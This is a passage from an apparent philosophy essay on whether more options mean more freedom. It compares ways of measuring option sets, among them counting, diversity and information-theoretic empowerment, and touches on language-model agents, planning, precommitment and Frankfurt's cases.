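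*The experience of freedom in decisions* (Lau, Hiemisch and Baumeister, 2015) casts doubt on whether people would describe such experiences as freer. Six experiments tested whether the feeling of freedom comes from the process of choosing, including how many options there are and how much the reasons conflict, or from the prospect of a good outcome. The second explanation did much better. Participants felt freer when choosing between two equally good options than between two equally bad ones, and when deciding was easy. The number of options, the complexity of the decision and conflict among reasons generally had no effect or made people feel less free.

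These results suggest that Sartre's young man would not feel especially free, since his decision is agonising and either choice means giving up something he loves. They also suggest that the cancer patient feels unfree partly because both of his options are awful. It would be fairer to compare the young man with someone choosing between two equally delightful beaches that are as similar as the patient's options. Sripada should expect her to feel less free than the young man, but if Lau and colleagues are right, she will probably feel freer.

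Later work by the same group is more favourable to Sripada's view. Research Outreach's *Do we feel free when we make hard decisions?* (2021) describes a study in which participants chose which of three children's homes should receive a donation. They felt freest when the information about the homes didn't conflict, yet they judged high-conflict decisions to be less predetermined and more self-determined. The pattern was the same in samples from the United States and Germany. People may therefore recognise that a choice like the young man's is up to him in a special way, even if making it doesn't feel free. *Functional Freedom* likewise distinguishes the freedom people feel from the freedom a theory would attribute to them.

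Sripada could say that the spaciousness he has in mind is not what participants report when they rate how free they feel. That may be true, but then he needs a reason to think that spaciousness is an experience of freedom. A compatibilist who relies on the control condition can accept that the two men have different experiences and attribute the difference to how much is at stake or how different the two futures look. The argument shows that people notice when their options differ in ways that matter to them, but it gives little independent support to the claim that such differences make them freer.

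### How people come up with options

Psychologists have mostly studied decisions by giving people a set of options, such as buttons to press. Kalis and colleagues point out that somebody who has just missed a train is given no such set. They define options as representations of candidates for goal-directed action. A person at least provisionally intends to achieve a goal, but she can consider an option without intending to take it. For example, someone who wants to lose weight may consider surgery without wanting it at all.

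They also observe that people who generate options do not try to list everything they could do. People rarely think of buying seven cans of tomatoes and buying eight as separate options. Options usually come to mind already partly evaluated, guided by what the person likes or is trying to do. This fits Sripada's view that trivial variations shouldn't count, since people seldom think of them.

Where options come from is less clear. In *Option generation in decision-making research*, a reply to Kalis and colleagues, Kolodny (2013) argued that they had explained what option generation is but not how it happens, and called for computational models. In *Option generation in decision making*, Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä (2015) contrasted accounts in which people draw options mainly from memory with accounts in which they also search for new ideas. They described the existing evidence as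 scattered and inconclusive.

In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues propose a model of the kind Kolodny asked for. It uses two estimates of how good an action is. The cached value is a rough average of how well the action has turned out in the past, and a person can retrieve it almost instantly. The context-specific value is how well the action would turn out now, which takes time to work out. Steak may have a high cached value but a low context-specific value when tonight's guest is a vegetarian. According to the model, people use cached values to bring a few options to mind and context-specific values to choose among them.

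The researchers used a simulation to show why this would be efficient. An agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Evaluating an action takes 1 unit and performing one takes 25. If the agent evaluates all 1,000, it makes the best possible choice but can act only once. If it always acts on cached value, it can act 41 times but will often choose badly. If it evaluates five promising candidates each time, it uses 30 units per choice, so it can act 34 times and choose fairly well. Whenever cached values did not perfectly predict the values of actions in the present context, the agent earned the most reward by evaluating between 2 and 12 candidates.

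Experiments suggest that people do something similar. In one, 185 participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They chose a dinner and then listed every food that had come to mind. They liked about two thirds of the listed foods more than average, but only about half were better than average for the occasion. Of the foods they chose, 85 per cent were better than average for the occasion. When other participants had to name the meal they would *least* like someone to cook for them, foods they liked often came to mind anyway. Liked foods came to mind in this task over six times as often as disliked foods did when people were choosing the meal they wanted most.

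These findings blur Sripada's distinction between construction and selection. He ties freedom to constructing options and rationality to selecting among them, but if Morris and colleagues are right, evaluation already influences which options an agent constructs, favouring what has worked before. The student is more likely to think of the beach if she enjoyed it last year. That is useful if this year resembles last year, but otherwise it may keep her from thinking of something better.

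People also consider few options. In a pilot experiment by Morris and colleagues, participants had between 5 and 25 seconds to say what they would like someone to cook for them. On average, they reported considering 3.7 foods, and an extra 20 seconds added less than one. Across the studies, people typically reported between two and four candidates. These numbers depend on people's memory of their thoughts, and the decisions were quick and unimportant. The researchers expect that in practice people often generate some candidates, evaluate them and then generate more. Someone who spends weeks deciding whether to leave medicine may consider many more than four options.

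Even so, the results create a problem for the claim that human option sets are vast. If the relevant set contains only the options an agent represents when she decides, a person choosing dinner has about four and a rat at a fork has at least two. Any large difference in freedom between them would have to come from how diverse the options are and how much they matter to the agent. Sripada could instead count every option a person could construct, which would make the human set vast again. But then she would never have thought of most of the options that made her free. Nahmias holds that unimagined options are "typically not really options", and Sripada's own treatment of technology implies much the same.

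His view is most defensible as the claim that a person's latitude depends on how readily she can construct options that matter to her. The number of options she has in mind at a given moment is only a rough sign of this capacity. The student considers only a handful of plans at once, but she can replace any that seem unsatisfactory, even with plans of a completely different kind. The rat, as far as anyone knows, can do very little of this.

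## How to measure the size of an option set

The student can construct a wider range of options than the rat, but "wider" could mean several things. One could ask whether her option set includes all of the rat's options, count the options in each set, estimate how much the options differ, or calculate how far each agent's actions determine what it later senses. These methods give different answers even in simple cases. Cote (2021) points out in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* that people who measure freedom differently usually disagree about what it is to be freer. Economists who disagree over how best to estimate inflation, by contrast, have roughly the same quantity in mind.

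### Inclusion

McCarthy's rough rule for comparing freedom belongs to a part of his 2005 paper that he called less worked out than the rest. Situation s1 is at least as free as situation s2 if everything the agent could achieve with one action in s2 is something it could also achieve with one action in s1:

```
s1 is at least as free as s2 if, for every condition f:
    if f holds in Result(a, s2) for some action a,
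    then f holds in Result(b, s1) for some action b
```

One of his examples is a man who drives to work instead of cycling so that he can shop on the way home if he wants to. Suppose that by bike he could only go straight home or visit a friend. If by car he can do both and also bring home a week's groceries, driving makes him freer by this rule. Nobody has to decide how much the groceries are worth, because driving adds this option without removing any.

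But if the cyclist can also ride home through a park that is closed to cars, each man can do something the other can't, and the rule does not rank them. Most pairs of sets are like this. If each of ten results may or may not be open to an agent, there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible sets of results, counting the empty one, and 523,776 pairs of different sets. For one set to contain the other, each result must be in both sets, only in the larger one, or in neither. That gives 3^10 cases, or 58,025 after leaving out the 1,024 in which the sets are identical. The rule therefore ranks about 11 per cent of the pairs. With 20 possible results, it ranks about 0.6 per cent.

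Real situations often have many options in common, so the rule may work better in practice than these figures suggest. Still, even one of McCarthy's own examples is a problem for it. He says that if he escaped from Cuba, he would have more choice about what to read and write and where to travel. But someone who has escaped can no longer drop in on his relatives in Havana, so under a strict reading of the rule he does not count as freer than before.

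The rule also covers only what a person can achieve with a single action. Becoming a doctor takes many actions, so a place at medical school doesn't count for the student as a way of becoming one. Allowing sequences of actions would fix this but would not help with the unranked pairs. The rule can also rank one option set above another for trivial reasons. For example, the second bus to the studio lets the student achieve one more result, so by this rule it makes her freer.

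### Counting

Counting the options in each set gets rid of the gaps. Pattanaik and Xu showed in 1990 that anyone who accepts three innocent-looking axioms has to rank sets in this way. In the notation below, A ≿ B means that set A offers at least as much freedom as set B, ≻ means "more", and ~ means "equally much":

```
1. No choice, no difference:  {x} ~ {y}
2. Strict monotonicity:       {x, y} ≻ {x}, if x and y differ
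3. Independence:              A ≿ B if and only if A ∪ {z} ≿ B ∪ {z},
                              if z is in neither A nor B
```

The first axiom is that all sets with a single option offer equal freedom, since none gives the agent a choice. The second is that two options offer more freedom than one of them alone. The third is that adding the same new option to two sets leaves their ranking unchanged.

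To see why counting follows, take any two sets of two options, such as {a, b} and {c, d}. By the first axiom, {a} and {c} offer equal freedom, and adding b to both makes {a, b} equal to {c, b}. Likewise, {b} and {d} are equal, and adding c to both makes {c, b} equal to {c, d}. If the ranking is consistent, {a, b} must therefore equal {c, d}. The same argument shows that all sets of three are equal, and so on for larger sets. The second axiom puts a set of two above a set of one, and adding the same option to both puts a set of three above a set of two. The larger set therefore always offers more freedom.

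The axioms do not account for how similar the options are. Suppose one traveller can only take the train and another can only take a red car. They are equally free by the first axiom. If both can now also take a blue car, they are still equally free by independence, even though the first can choose between a train and a car while the second can choose only the colour of a car. Independence fails here because the blue car is almost a copy of the red car the second traveller already has. Cote reports that Pattanaik and Xu themselves found the counting rule absurd and later rejected assumptions that had led to it.

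Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, objected that counting also ignores how good the options are, so three dreadful options count for as much as three wonderful ones. He rejected the first axiom too, because a person whose only option is the life she would have chosen anyway seems better placed than one whose only option is a life she hates.

Cote defends the first axiom. He thinks it obvious that two people with no choice are equally unfree, whatever each is forced to do. He also thinks that the quality of a person's options affects how valuable her freedom is, not how much of it she has. On this view, the patient and the holidaymaker are equally free, but the holidaymaker's freedom is worth more to her. This is a good answer when all the options are bad, but it is less convincing when the extra options are ones that nobody would take. For example, the student would hardly be freer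 if she could also spend her holiday standing in a cold shower.

In 1998, Pattanaik and Xu proposed a rule for such cases, under which an added option increases an agent's freedom only if some reasonable person could prefer it to everything already in the set. The cold shower does not meet this condition, but the second bus probably does, because a reasonable person might want five more minutes in bed. The rule therefore does not remove near-copies.

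Counting also requires a way to tell where one option ends and another begins. A driver who signals a turn by hand moves her arm, extends it out of the window and signals. If these are three acts, there may be no limit to how many acts she performs, since one could describe the movement in endless other ways. The philosopher Ian Carter, whose work Cote examines at length, treats them as one bodily movement with three descriptions. He weights each available movement by how much space and time its foreseeable effects take up, and counts overlapping effects only once. If one person can start an avalanche by clapping and another can't, clapping adds more to the first person's freedom. Carter argues that this method accounts for the variety of options, because similar acts tend to have overlapping effects. But few people would accept a measure of freedom that gives the power to start an avalanche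 far more weight than the power to write a poem.

Carter builds on a formula by the philosopher Hillel Steiner, in which a person's freedom is F / (F + U). F is the number of actions nobody prevents her from doing, and U is the number somebody does prevent. Someone with three open actions and one blocked action scores 0.75. The formula may suit political freedom, but it is no use for comparing the student with the rat, because a rat that nobody interferes with has a U of zero and scores 1, the maximum, even if it can do only two things.

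### Diversity

Latitude, in Sripada's sense, depends partly on how spread out an agent's options are in a space with one axis for each of the agent's cares. An option's position on an axis depends on whether it serves that care, sets it back or does neither. Sripada does not specify how to calculate distances in this space. The scores and straight-line distance used here are only an illustration.

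Suppose the student cares about her career, her family and her art, and scores each option 1, 0 or -1 on each of these:

| Option | Career | Family | Art |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch up on biochemistry | 1 | 0 | -1 |
| Visit her family | 0 | 1 | -1 |
| Paint all week | -1 | 0 | 1 |

To find the distance between two options, one takes the difference between their scores on each axis, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. Biochemistry and the family visit are about 1.41 apart, the family visit and painting about 2.45, and biochemistry and painting about 2.83, which gives a mean distance of about 2.23. If her options were instead to study biochemistry in her room, in the library or in a café, a simple count would still give three, but all three would score (1, 0, -1) and the mean distance would be 0.

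The mean handles this case well but fails when the student gains an option. Suppose she can visit her family, paint, or study biochemistry in her room, and then discovers that the library is open too. Studying there has the same scores as studying in her room, so the distance between the two is 0, and the mean distance falls from 2.23 to 1.82. By this measure her option set has shrunk, even though she has lost nothing. Adding up the distances has the opposite fault, because the total rises from about 6.69 to 10.93 even though she has only gained a copy of an option she already had.

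The economists Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe avoided both faults in a theory of diversity that they published in 2002. They assign weights to attributes that options may have. The diversity of a set is the total weight of all the attributes that at least one of its members has:

```
Diversity(S) = sum of the weights of all attributes
               that at least one option in S has
```

Suppose the attributes are "serves the student's career", "serves her family" and "serves her art", each with a weight of 1. Biochemistry, the family visit and painting together have a diversity of 3, while three ways of studying biochemistry have a diversity of 1. Opening the library doesn't change the diversity. An added option contributes only the attributes that the set lacks, so it tends to add less to a large set than to a small one.

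The difficulty with this approach is that the result depends on the choice of attributes and weights. If "spares her an early start" gets its own weight, the second bus adds to the student's freedom again. Sripada's space has a similar weakness. If the student cares separately about oils and watercolours, rather than about art as a whole, the space gains an axis. If each of her options scores the same on both as it did on art, the mean distance rises from 2.23 to about 2.68, although her options haven't changed. Nehring and Puppe's approach can avoid this by splitting the weight of art between the two new attributes, but somebody has to decide to split the weight rather than double it.

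Intuitions about diversity can also conflict. Cote describes results by the philosopher Martin van Hees, who proved in 2004 that some plausible requirements on a ranking by diversity cannot all be met. Of the four approaches, diversity is probably the closest to what people mean when they say the student is freer than the rat. It is also the hardest to apply without assuming the answer, because whoever chooses the axes largely decides which differences count.

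### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has, without requiring anyone to decide which options matter. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted a measure general enough to apply to a bacterium, a chimpanzee or a robot. They noticed that players of the board game Othello do better on average when they have more moves available. But they saw two problems with simply counting actions: different actions can have the same result, and the same action can have different results.

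They therefore treated an agent's actions as a signal that it sends through the world to its own sensors. If an observer could work out from the agent's later sensor readings exactly what it had done, its actions would have made a great deal of difference to what it sensed. If the readings were the same whatever it did, its actions would have made none. Information theory measures this in bits. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If A is a sequence of actions and S is what the agent senses afterwards, the formula is equivalent to:

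```
I(A; S)     = H(S) - H(S given A)
Empowerment = the highest value of I(A; S) over all
              ways of distributing probability among
              the possible action sequences
```

H(S) is the uncertainty about what the agent will sense, and H(S given A) is the uncertainty that remains once the agent's actions are known. Their difference is called mutual information. If every sequence of actions has a fixed result, knowing the actions removes all uncertainty, so H(S given A) is zero. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart.

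A simple example is a robot on a grid that can move one cell up, down, left or right and can sense where it is. From an open cell it can reach four cells in one move, so its empowerment is log2(4), or 2 bits. In a corner, walls block two of its moves, and trying either leaves it where it is. That gives three possible results, so its empowerment is log2(3), or about 1.58 bits. With two moves from an open cell it has 16 possible plans, but many end in the same place; for example, up then right leads to the same cell as right then up. The plans lead to only nine different cells, so its empowerment is log2(9), or about 3.17 bits, rather than the 4 bits it would have if every plan led to a different cell.

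Klyubin and colleagues' companion paper *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* gives the robot a fifth action, doing nothing. The robot can then carry out 3,125 sequences of five actions but reach only 61 cells, which gives it about 5.93 bits. An immovable box near the robot lowers this figure slightly by getting in the way. A box that the robot can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the robot then controls the final position of the box as well as its own. If the robot's sensors don't register the box, the figure goes back to 5.93.

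The measure also accounts for chance. Suppose the floor were so slippery that every move sent the robot to a random neighbouring cell. The robot would still have four actions and four possible results, but its empowerment would be zero because its choice of action would not affect where it went.

This measure counts the student's six possible schedules for three tasks as different options only if she can sense or remember the difference afterwards. If she notices only that all three tasks are done, every schedule has the same result and they give her 0 bits. If she also remembers the order, they give her log2(6), or about 2.58 bits. Sripada's imaginary creature has 10^20 plans open to it, but the measure would count fewer options, because most sequences of running, pushing and chewing would presumably leave it in much the same state as many others.

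But empowerment treats all the differences that an agent can sense as equal. If the student can hold her little finger in 1,000 positions that she can tell apart, she gains about 10 bits. A choice between medicine and painting, measured only by which of the two she ends up doing, gives her 1 bit. Klyubin and colleagues accept this consequence. In one of their examples, an animal living in complete darkness can produce a flash of light that it can see. Its eyes and the flash both contribute to its empowerment, whether or not the flash is useful.

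An agent can have empowerment without knowing what it could do. Klyubin and colleagues describe empowerment as what an agent could do in principle, which may differ from what it does. They use "free will", in inverted commas, only to mean that an agent can perform any sequence of actions regardless of its circumstances. A remote-controlled car, which plans nothing, has as much empowerment as a self-driving car with the same motor, steering and sensors.

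### Empowerment estimates for language-model agents

Empowerment is easy to calculate on a small grid, but a web page can have endless possible states, and a language model can describe the same state in many ways. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) trained neural networks to estimate a related quantity from records of what agents saw and did. The networks learn to distinguish states that followed an action from states taken at random from other records. The more their predictions of later states improve when they are given the agent's action as well as its current state, the more difference its actions made.

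They estimate *effective* empowerment, which depends on the actions an agent tends to take, not on the best distribution of actions it could have used. An agent that always does the same thing in a given situation has no effective empowerment there, however many other actions are open to it. This is odd for a measure of freedom, because Greedy John, who always takes the $2 million, would score zero even though he compares two options and prefers one. In the experiments, the agents had different goals on different runs, so their actions in the same state could vary.

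On small grids and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, the researchers could check the estimates against direct calculations, and the two agreed well. Removing the instructions to reason step by step before acting reduced effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. The agents could make the same moves in both conditions, so the drop came from how they used those moves. This suggests that effective empowerment depends partly on how an agent thinks, although researchers estimate it only from what the agent does.

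Song and colleagues also tested agents on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. On a copy of the discussion site Reddit, they estimated effective empowerment at 0.71 bits for GPT-4o, 0.42 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini and 0.39 for o3. On three of the four sites, models with higher estimates tended to score better on a measure that rewards finishing tasks quickly. But o3 had a lower estimate than GPT-4o on every site, even though it completed more tasks overall (99 of 655, compared with 92). The researchers note that o3 took more steps to finish. Effective empowerment may therefore depend as much on how directly a model completes tasks as on how much it can do.

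Some models scored high because they made mistakes. In 40 per cent of its Reddit runs, Qwen2.5 went to the real site instead of the copy, and the wide variety of unrelated pages it reached inflated its estimate. In a test of customer service for a shop, the smaller models made up invalid commands and received many different error messages. They scored higher than a larger model because their actions had a measurable effect on what they saw next. The number of distinct outcomes an agent can bring about is a poor guide to its abilities if most of them are error messages. Song and colleagues make a point similar to Sen's, that one strong job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones.

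Other researchers have used empowerment to train an AI system to leave more decisions to people. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant trained to write the predictable parts of a program and stop when the next step becomes uncertain, so that the programmer makes that decision. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, and people accepted them more often. But the method uses unpredictability as a stand-in for control. A line that is hard to predict often involves a real decision, but it could also be hard to predict because there are several trivially different ways to write the same thing.

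### Where the measures disagree

Suppose one student can only take one of three buses to the studio, at nine, five past nine or ten past, and will then paint all week. Another can either study biochemistry or paint all week, but has only one way of doing each. The measures compare their option sets as follows, using the same scores for career, family and art as before:

| Measure | Three buses | Studying or painting | Larger set |
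|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | – | – | Unranked |
| Counting | 3 | 2 | Three buses |
| Mean distance between options | 0 | 2.83 | Studying or painting |
| Empowerment, measured on arrival | 1.58 bits | 1 bit | Three buses |
| Empowerment, measured at the end of the week | 0 bits | 1 bit | Studying or painting |

Inclusion doesn't rank the two students' option sets, because only the first student can choose when to arrive and only the second can choose to study. Both empowerment results assume that each student can sense when she arrives and what she is doing that week, but that by the end of the week her arrival time no longer affects anything she senses. A longer horizon removes some trivial differences without anyone having to say what the student cares about, but not all of them, since a scratch on her hand might outlast the effects of an important conversation.

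The measures differ mainly in when two options count as separate. Under inclusion, any difference in what the agent can achieve is enough. Under counting, it depends on how someone drew up the list. For Sripada, the options must differ in how they bear on what the agent cares about, while for empowerment they must lead to different sensations. Of these, only Sripada's standard explains why giving up medicine for painting matters more than catching a later bus, but it applies only to agents that care about something.

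The measures also differ in whether the agent has to represent its options. Sripada's requires this because his option sets are mental. Counting works for any set, as does Nehring and Puppe's theory, so their results depend on whether the set contains the options an agent has in mind or everything it could do. McCarthy's inclusion rule can be applied either to what an agent could actually achieve or to what it believes it could achieve. He also imagined agents that choose an action because it will leave them freer afterwards, and such agents would have to represent their future options. Empowerment in its original form doesn't require the agent to represent its options, because it depends only on the agent's body, sensors and surroundings.

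In every position, McCarthy's two tic-tac-toe programs have the same moves available and play the same one, so they have the same number of available options, the same empowerment and the same effective empowerment. But only the program that compares its moves has free will in his sense. Measures of what an agent does or could do can't distinguish the two programs, so they can't determine how free an agent's will is if that depends on the options it represents.

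It might be possible to adapt empowerment by calculating it from the agent's own model of what its actions would do. Klyubin and colleagues note that an agent that estimated its own empowerment would know which actions lead to which situations and could use this knowledge to plan. This calculation would leave out restaurants the agent has never heard of, but it would include the creek that Twin Jane wrongly believes she can cross. Measuring the options an agent both has and represents would therefore require checking the agent's model against the world.

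## Whether more options always bring more freedom

Even if everyone agreed on how to measure option sets, the agent with the larger set might not always be freer. She may be unable to manage all her options, or one of them may tempt her away from everything else she wants. People also give up options on purpose, and some regard their inability to act against their deepest commitments as a kind of freedom.

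### Options an agent cannot control

Daniel Dennett borrows the term *degree of freedom* from engineering, where it means one of the independent ways in which a system can vary. His example in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019) is a drone, which can move left and right or up and down, and can turn in three ways, called yaw, pitch and roll. The remote control needs a button, knob or joystick for each movement the operator is to control. Without one for rolling, the drone may still roll in the wind, but the operator can't do anything about it. Dennett concludes that each degree of freedom is "an opportunity for – or a need for – control".

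An option is one combination of settings across all of a system's degrees of freedom. A drone with five degrees of freedom and ten settings for each would give its operator 10^5, or 100,000, options. A sixth would raise the total to a million but give the operator one more thing to manage. Locking two of the original five would leave only 1,000 options and make the drone much easier to fly.

Fewer degrees of freedom don't always mean less control over the result. Dennett (2018), in *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, points out that the pilot of a hot-air balloon can readily control only one degree of freedom, its altitude. An experienced pilot who knows the winds can still steer, within limits, by moving up or down between air currents.

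Dennett thinks people have millions of degrees of freedom, mostly because almost anything can occur to them and they can respond to it in many ways. To concentrate on a problem, a person has to block most of the paths her thoughts could take. In an abstract in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Nijmegen Lectures October 2018* (2018), he writes that the problem of controlling these degrees of freedom is "never really solved". He describes free will as a powerful but vulnerable ability to control oneself, so on his view an agent gains little from options it cannot manage.

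Sripada can accept most of this. His account already includes the control condition, so an option that the agent could not take, however highly she valued it, adds nothing to her latitude. But Dennett also thinks that, once an agent meets this condition, becoming better at managing her options is part of having more free will. Sripada disagrees, and he uses his two imaginary creatures to argue his case.

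### Creatures A and B

Sripada compares two creatures. Creature A never considers more than a few simple, stereotyped actions, but it weighs them very accurately. Creature B plans far ahead and considers a vast and varied range of options, but it makes mistakes in weighing them, often overvaluing short-term gains or misjudging how its actions will affect others. Sripada thinks A is clearly more rational and B clearly freer, and he points out that we have different words for the different ways agency can go well.

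This is plausible for ordinary mistakes. If the student overrates the beach and regrets going, she has used her freedom badly but hasn't lost any of it. B is like a drone operator who has a joystick for every movement but often steers badly.

However, the comparison varies both the number of options and the accuracy of selection. B has so many more options than A that it could be freer overall even if accurate selection also contributed to freedom. A better test would give two creatures B's options but give only one of them A's accuracy. If accuracy beyond a minimum made no difference to freedom, the two would be equally free. That is easy to accept if the less accurate creature gets some facts wrong, but harder if it keeps giving in to temptation. Suppose the student wants above all to study for medical school, but goes to a party every evening instead. If she would go however highly she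 valued studying, then studying is no more open to her than going outside is to Luke, the agoraphobic man.

Sripada could reply that she no longer meets the control condition, since he requires selection to work at least minimally. That seems right, but it means some failures of selection reduce freedom. B is freer than A as long as its actions still depend on its evaluations, even if it misjudges some options and is less rational as a result. If it cannot act on its judgement, it becomes less free as well as less rational.

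Having more options can itself make people worse at choosing. *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets* describes evidence that people choose more slowly and more randomly when they have more options. If a set were so large that someone ended up picking at random, she would lose the control that made her options worth having. A moderate loss of accuracy is less serious. A person who finds the best of 30 options 40 per cent of the time is right less often than someone who finds the better of two options 90 per cent of the time. But her choice still depends heavily on her evaluations, because picking at random would find the best of 30 only about 3 per cent of the time.

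### Plans that close options

People often manage many options by making a plan and then no longer considering most of the alternatives. The philosopher Michael Bratman gave an influential account of this in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). On his view, an intention settles a question, so once the student intends to paint all week, she stops weighing painting against biochemistry and rules out anything that doesn't fit, such as extra shifts in the cafeteria. Her plan is also partial, so she still has to decide things like what to paint and where to buy canvas. She can reconsider if something important changes, but otherwise she tends to keep her intention.

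On Wednesday morning, the student therefore considers fewer alternatives to painting than before she made the plan. If freedom depended only on the options she represented at that moment, planning might seem to have made her less free. But she has also gained options, such as different things to paint. The options she no longer considers are still available, since the library is open and she could change her mind.

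Planning also lets her do things that she couldn't reliably do by deciding afresh each day. Suppose a large painting takes five consecutive days in the studio. If she decides anew each morning and has an 80 per cent chance of choosing the studio, her chance of finishing is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. If having a plan raises the daily chance to 98 per cent, her chance of finishing rises to 0.98^5, or about 90 per cent. Without the plan she has more left to decide each morning, but she can't count on finishing the painting.

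Whether planning reduces her freedom therefore depends on the length of time in question. Planning narrows what she considers on a given morning, but over a week or a lifetime it lets her choose among courses of action that she could not otherwise carry through. This benefit has a limit, because a person who could never reopen a plan would be stuck with it. *Autonomy and Options*, a philosophy paper on what range of choice is best for people, argues that we have an interest in carrying out the plans that matter to us and resisting temptations to abandon them. But we also have an interest in being able to revise them when we meet new ways of living.

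### Giving up options on purpose

Precommitment goes further than planning, because the agent makes some of her later options unavailable or harder to take. McCarthy's examples are an army that burns the bridge behind it and cannot retreat, a crew that nails its flag to the mast and cannot lower it to surrender, and a couple who promise at marriage to love each other for life. He suggested that people may want fewer choices because they fear their preferences will change, or because the commitment benefits them now. He added that he could not yet formalise when people want this.

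Under McCarthy's rule for comparing situations, an army that burns its bridge and gains no new options becomes less free. An agent that always chose the action leading to the most freedom would never do this. McCarthy thought only that people usually prefer more choices, and he did not recommend always maximizing freedom.

Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, because he feared he would change his mind. *Autonomy and Options* describes the chance to hear the song as an *enticing* option, one that people tend to take up once they have it. In the story, nobody who hears the song can resist it. Suppose Odysseus could otherwise either sail home or visit another island. The chance to steer towards the Sirens would give him a third option. But once he heard them, he would steer towards them however he had evaluated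 the other two, so adding the third option would take away his opportunity to do either of the others.

Odysseus having himself tied up is a counterexample to the claim that more options always bring more freedom. It is consistent with Sripada's account, because the control condition rules out the options that Odysseus could no longer choose. The essay *autonomy freedom and control* describes him as sacrificing freedoms to preserve his autonomy. That is true while he is tied up and can't move, but over the voyage as a whole the ropes let him carry out the plan he prefers.

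Commitments can also benefit people who have no trouble resisting temptation. Suppose an art department will lend its only large studio only to a student who is certain to use it all week. A student can get the studio only if she can bind herself, perhaps by leaving a large deposit. Likewise, a couple who could not make binding promises to each other could not choose a marriage built on them. The power to make commitments therefore adds to a person's options, even though using it leaves her with fewer later on.

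*Autonomy and Options* uses a similar point to reject the idea that autonomous people need as many and as varied options as possible. A person who can make binding commitments must be able to end up with fewer options than she could have had. But the paper also holds that a freely chosen commitment can leave someone with too few options to lead an autonomous life. An egalitarian marriage rules out some futures but leaves both partners with enough options. John Stuart Mill thought that the polygamous marriages of his time did not leave women with enough, even though he believed the women had entered them freely.

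### The yogi and the person who cannot do otherwise

People's cares can also limit their options. Sripada describes a yogi who cares only about deep meditation, not about food, sleep, family, pleasure or even staying alive. The yogi may be able to imagine going to a party, but going would express nothing he cares about. Sripada concludes that the yogi has very little freedom because he has only one way to express himself.

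Sripada admits that it may seem counterintuitive to say the yogi lacks some freedom, but he thinks this is because people picture someone who is merely very devoted, such as Mother Teresa. She gave priority to the poor but cared about other things too, including other moral requirements, such as not killing rich people to give their money to the poor. The yogi is far stranger, and Sripada thinks anyone who imagines him carefully will agree that he is less than fully free.

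Harry Frankfurt took a more favourable view of limits that come from what a person cares about. In *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), he introduced *volitional necessity*, which applies when someone cares about something so deeply that she cannot bring herself to act against it. One of his examples is Martin Luther's declaration that he could do no other. Luther was physically able to back down, but his own will stopped him, and he did not want it to be otherwise. An unwilling addict, by contrast, wishes his desire did not control him. Frankfurt thought a person could find volitional necessity liberating, and in later work he argued that someone whose will had no limits would have no settled identity.

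Frankfurt's view conflicts with Sripada's less than it may seem. Luther was unable to compromise on one matter, but he still cared about many things and had many ways to express himself. Volitional necessity may not even reduce a person's latitude. A mother who cannot bring herself to abandon her child loses no latitude if abandoning the child would serve nothing she cares about, because it was never an opportunity for self-expression.

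Sartre's young man, who must choose between fighting with the Resistance and staying with his mother, is a harder case. If he found that he couldn't leave her, he would lose an option that expressed his patriotism. He would then have less latitude to express himself, which would make him less free in Sripada's sense. Yet he might endorse this limit and feel relieved, and he would be freer in Frankfurt's sense because his will would no longer be divided.

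There is more to freedom than an undivided will. Otherwise, the yogi would be as free as anyone, and a person could become freer by getting rid of every care that conflicted with another. Isaiah Berlin made a similar objection to defining freedom as being able to do what one wants, since a slave could then become free by learning to want less. It also matters whether the limits are the person's own. Dennett agrees with Sam Harris's remark that a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings, but adds that loving them involves protecting them from anyone who would use them to control him.

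### Responsibility without alternatives

In Frankfurt's 1969 example of responsibility without alternatives, a hidden observer called Black wants another man, Jones, to perform a certain action. Suppose the action is voting for a new road. Black is an excellent judge of what Jones is about to decide and can make him decide to vote for the road, but would rather not intervene, so he waits. Jones decides for his own reasons to vote for the road, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have voted against it, because Black would have stopped him. But Black played no part in what happened, so his presence hardly seems to excuse Jones.

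Critics have asked how Black could know what Jones was about to decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, determinism seems to hold in the example, so an incompatibilist need not agree that Jones is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee it, Jones might still decide otherwise before Black can intervene.

Philosophers who accept the example need another account of Jones's control. Cyr's *Is Semicompatibilism Unstable?* describes one by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which focuses on the process that produces an action. That process must be the agent's own and must respond to reasons. An agent using it must recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, including some moral reasons, and in at least one possible situation must recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it. Jones's ordinary deliberation can meet this standard, even though Black would step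 in if it were about to lead to a different vote.

The control condition therefore needs careful wording. If Jones had evaluated the road differently, he would still have voted the same way, because Black would have intervened. Without that intervention, his deliberation would have led to a different vote.

If the example works, it shows that responsibility doesn't require available alternatives, but not that Jones is as free as a voter nobody is watching. On Sripada's account, Jones can be responsible because his vote expresses something he cares about, while his freedom depends on how many other ways he could have expressed himself. Jones still represents the same options, but Black has left only one of them available. If latitude requires options to be both represented and available, Black has reduced Jones's latitude without Jones noticing.

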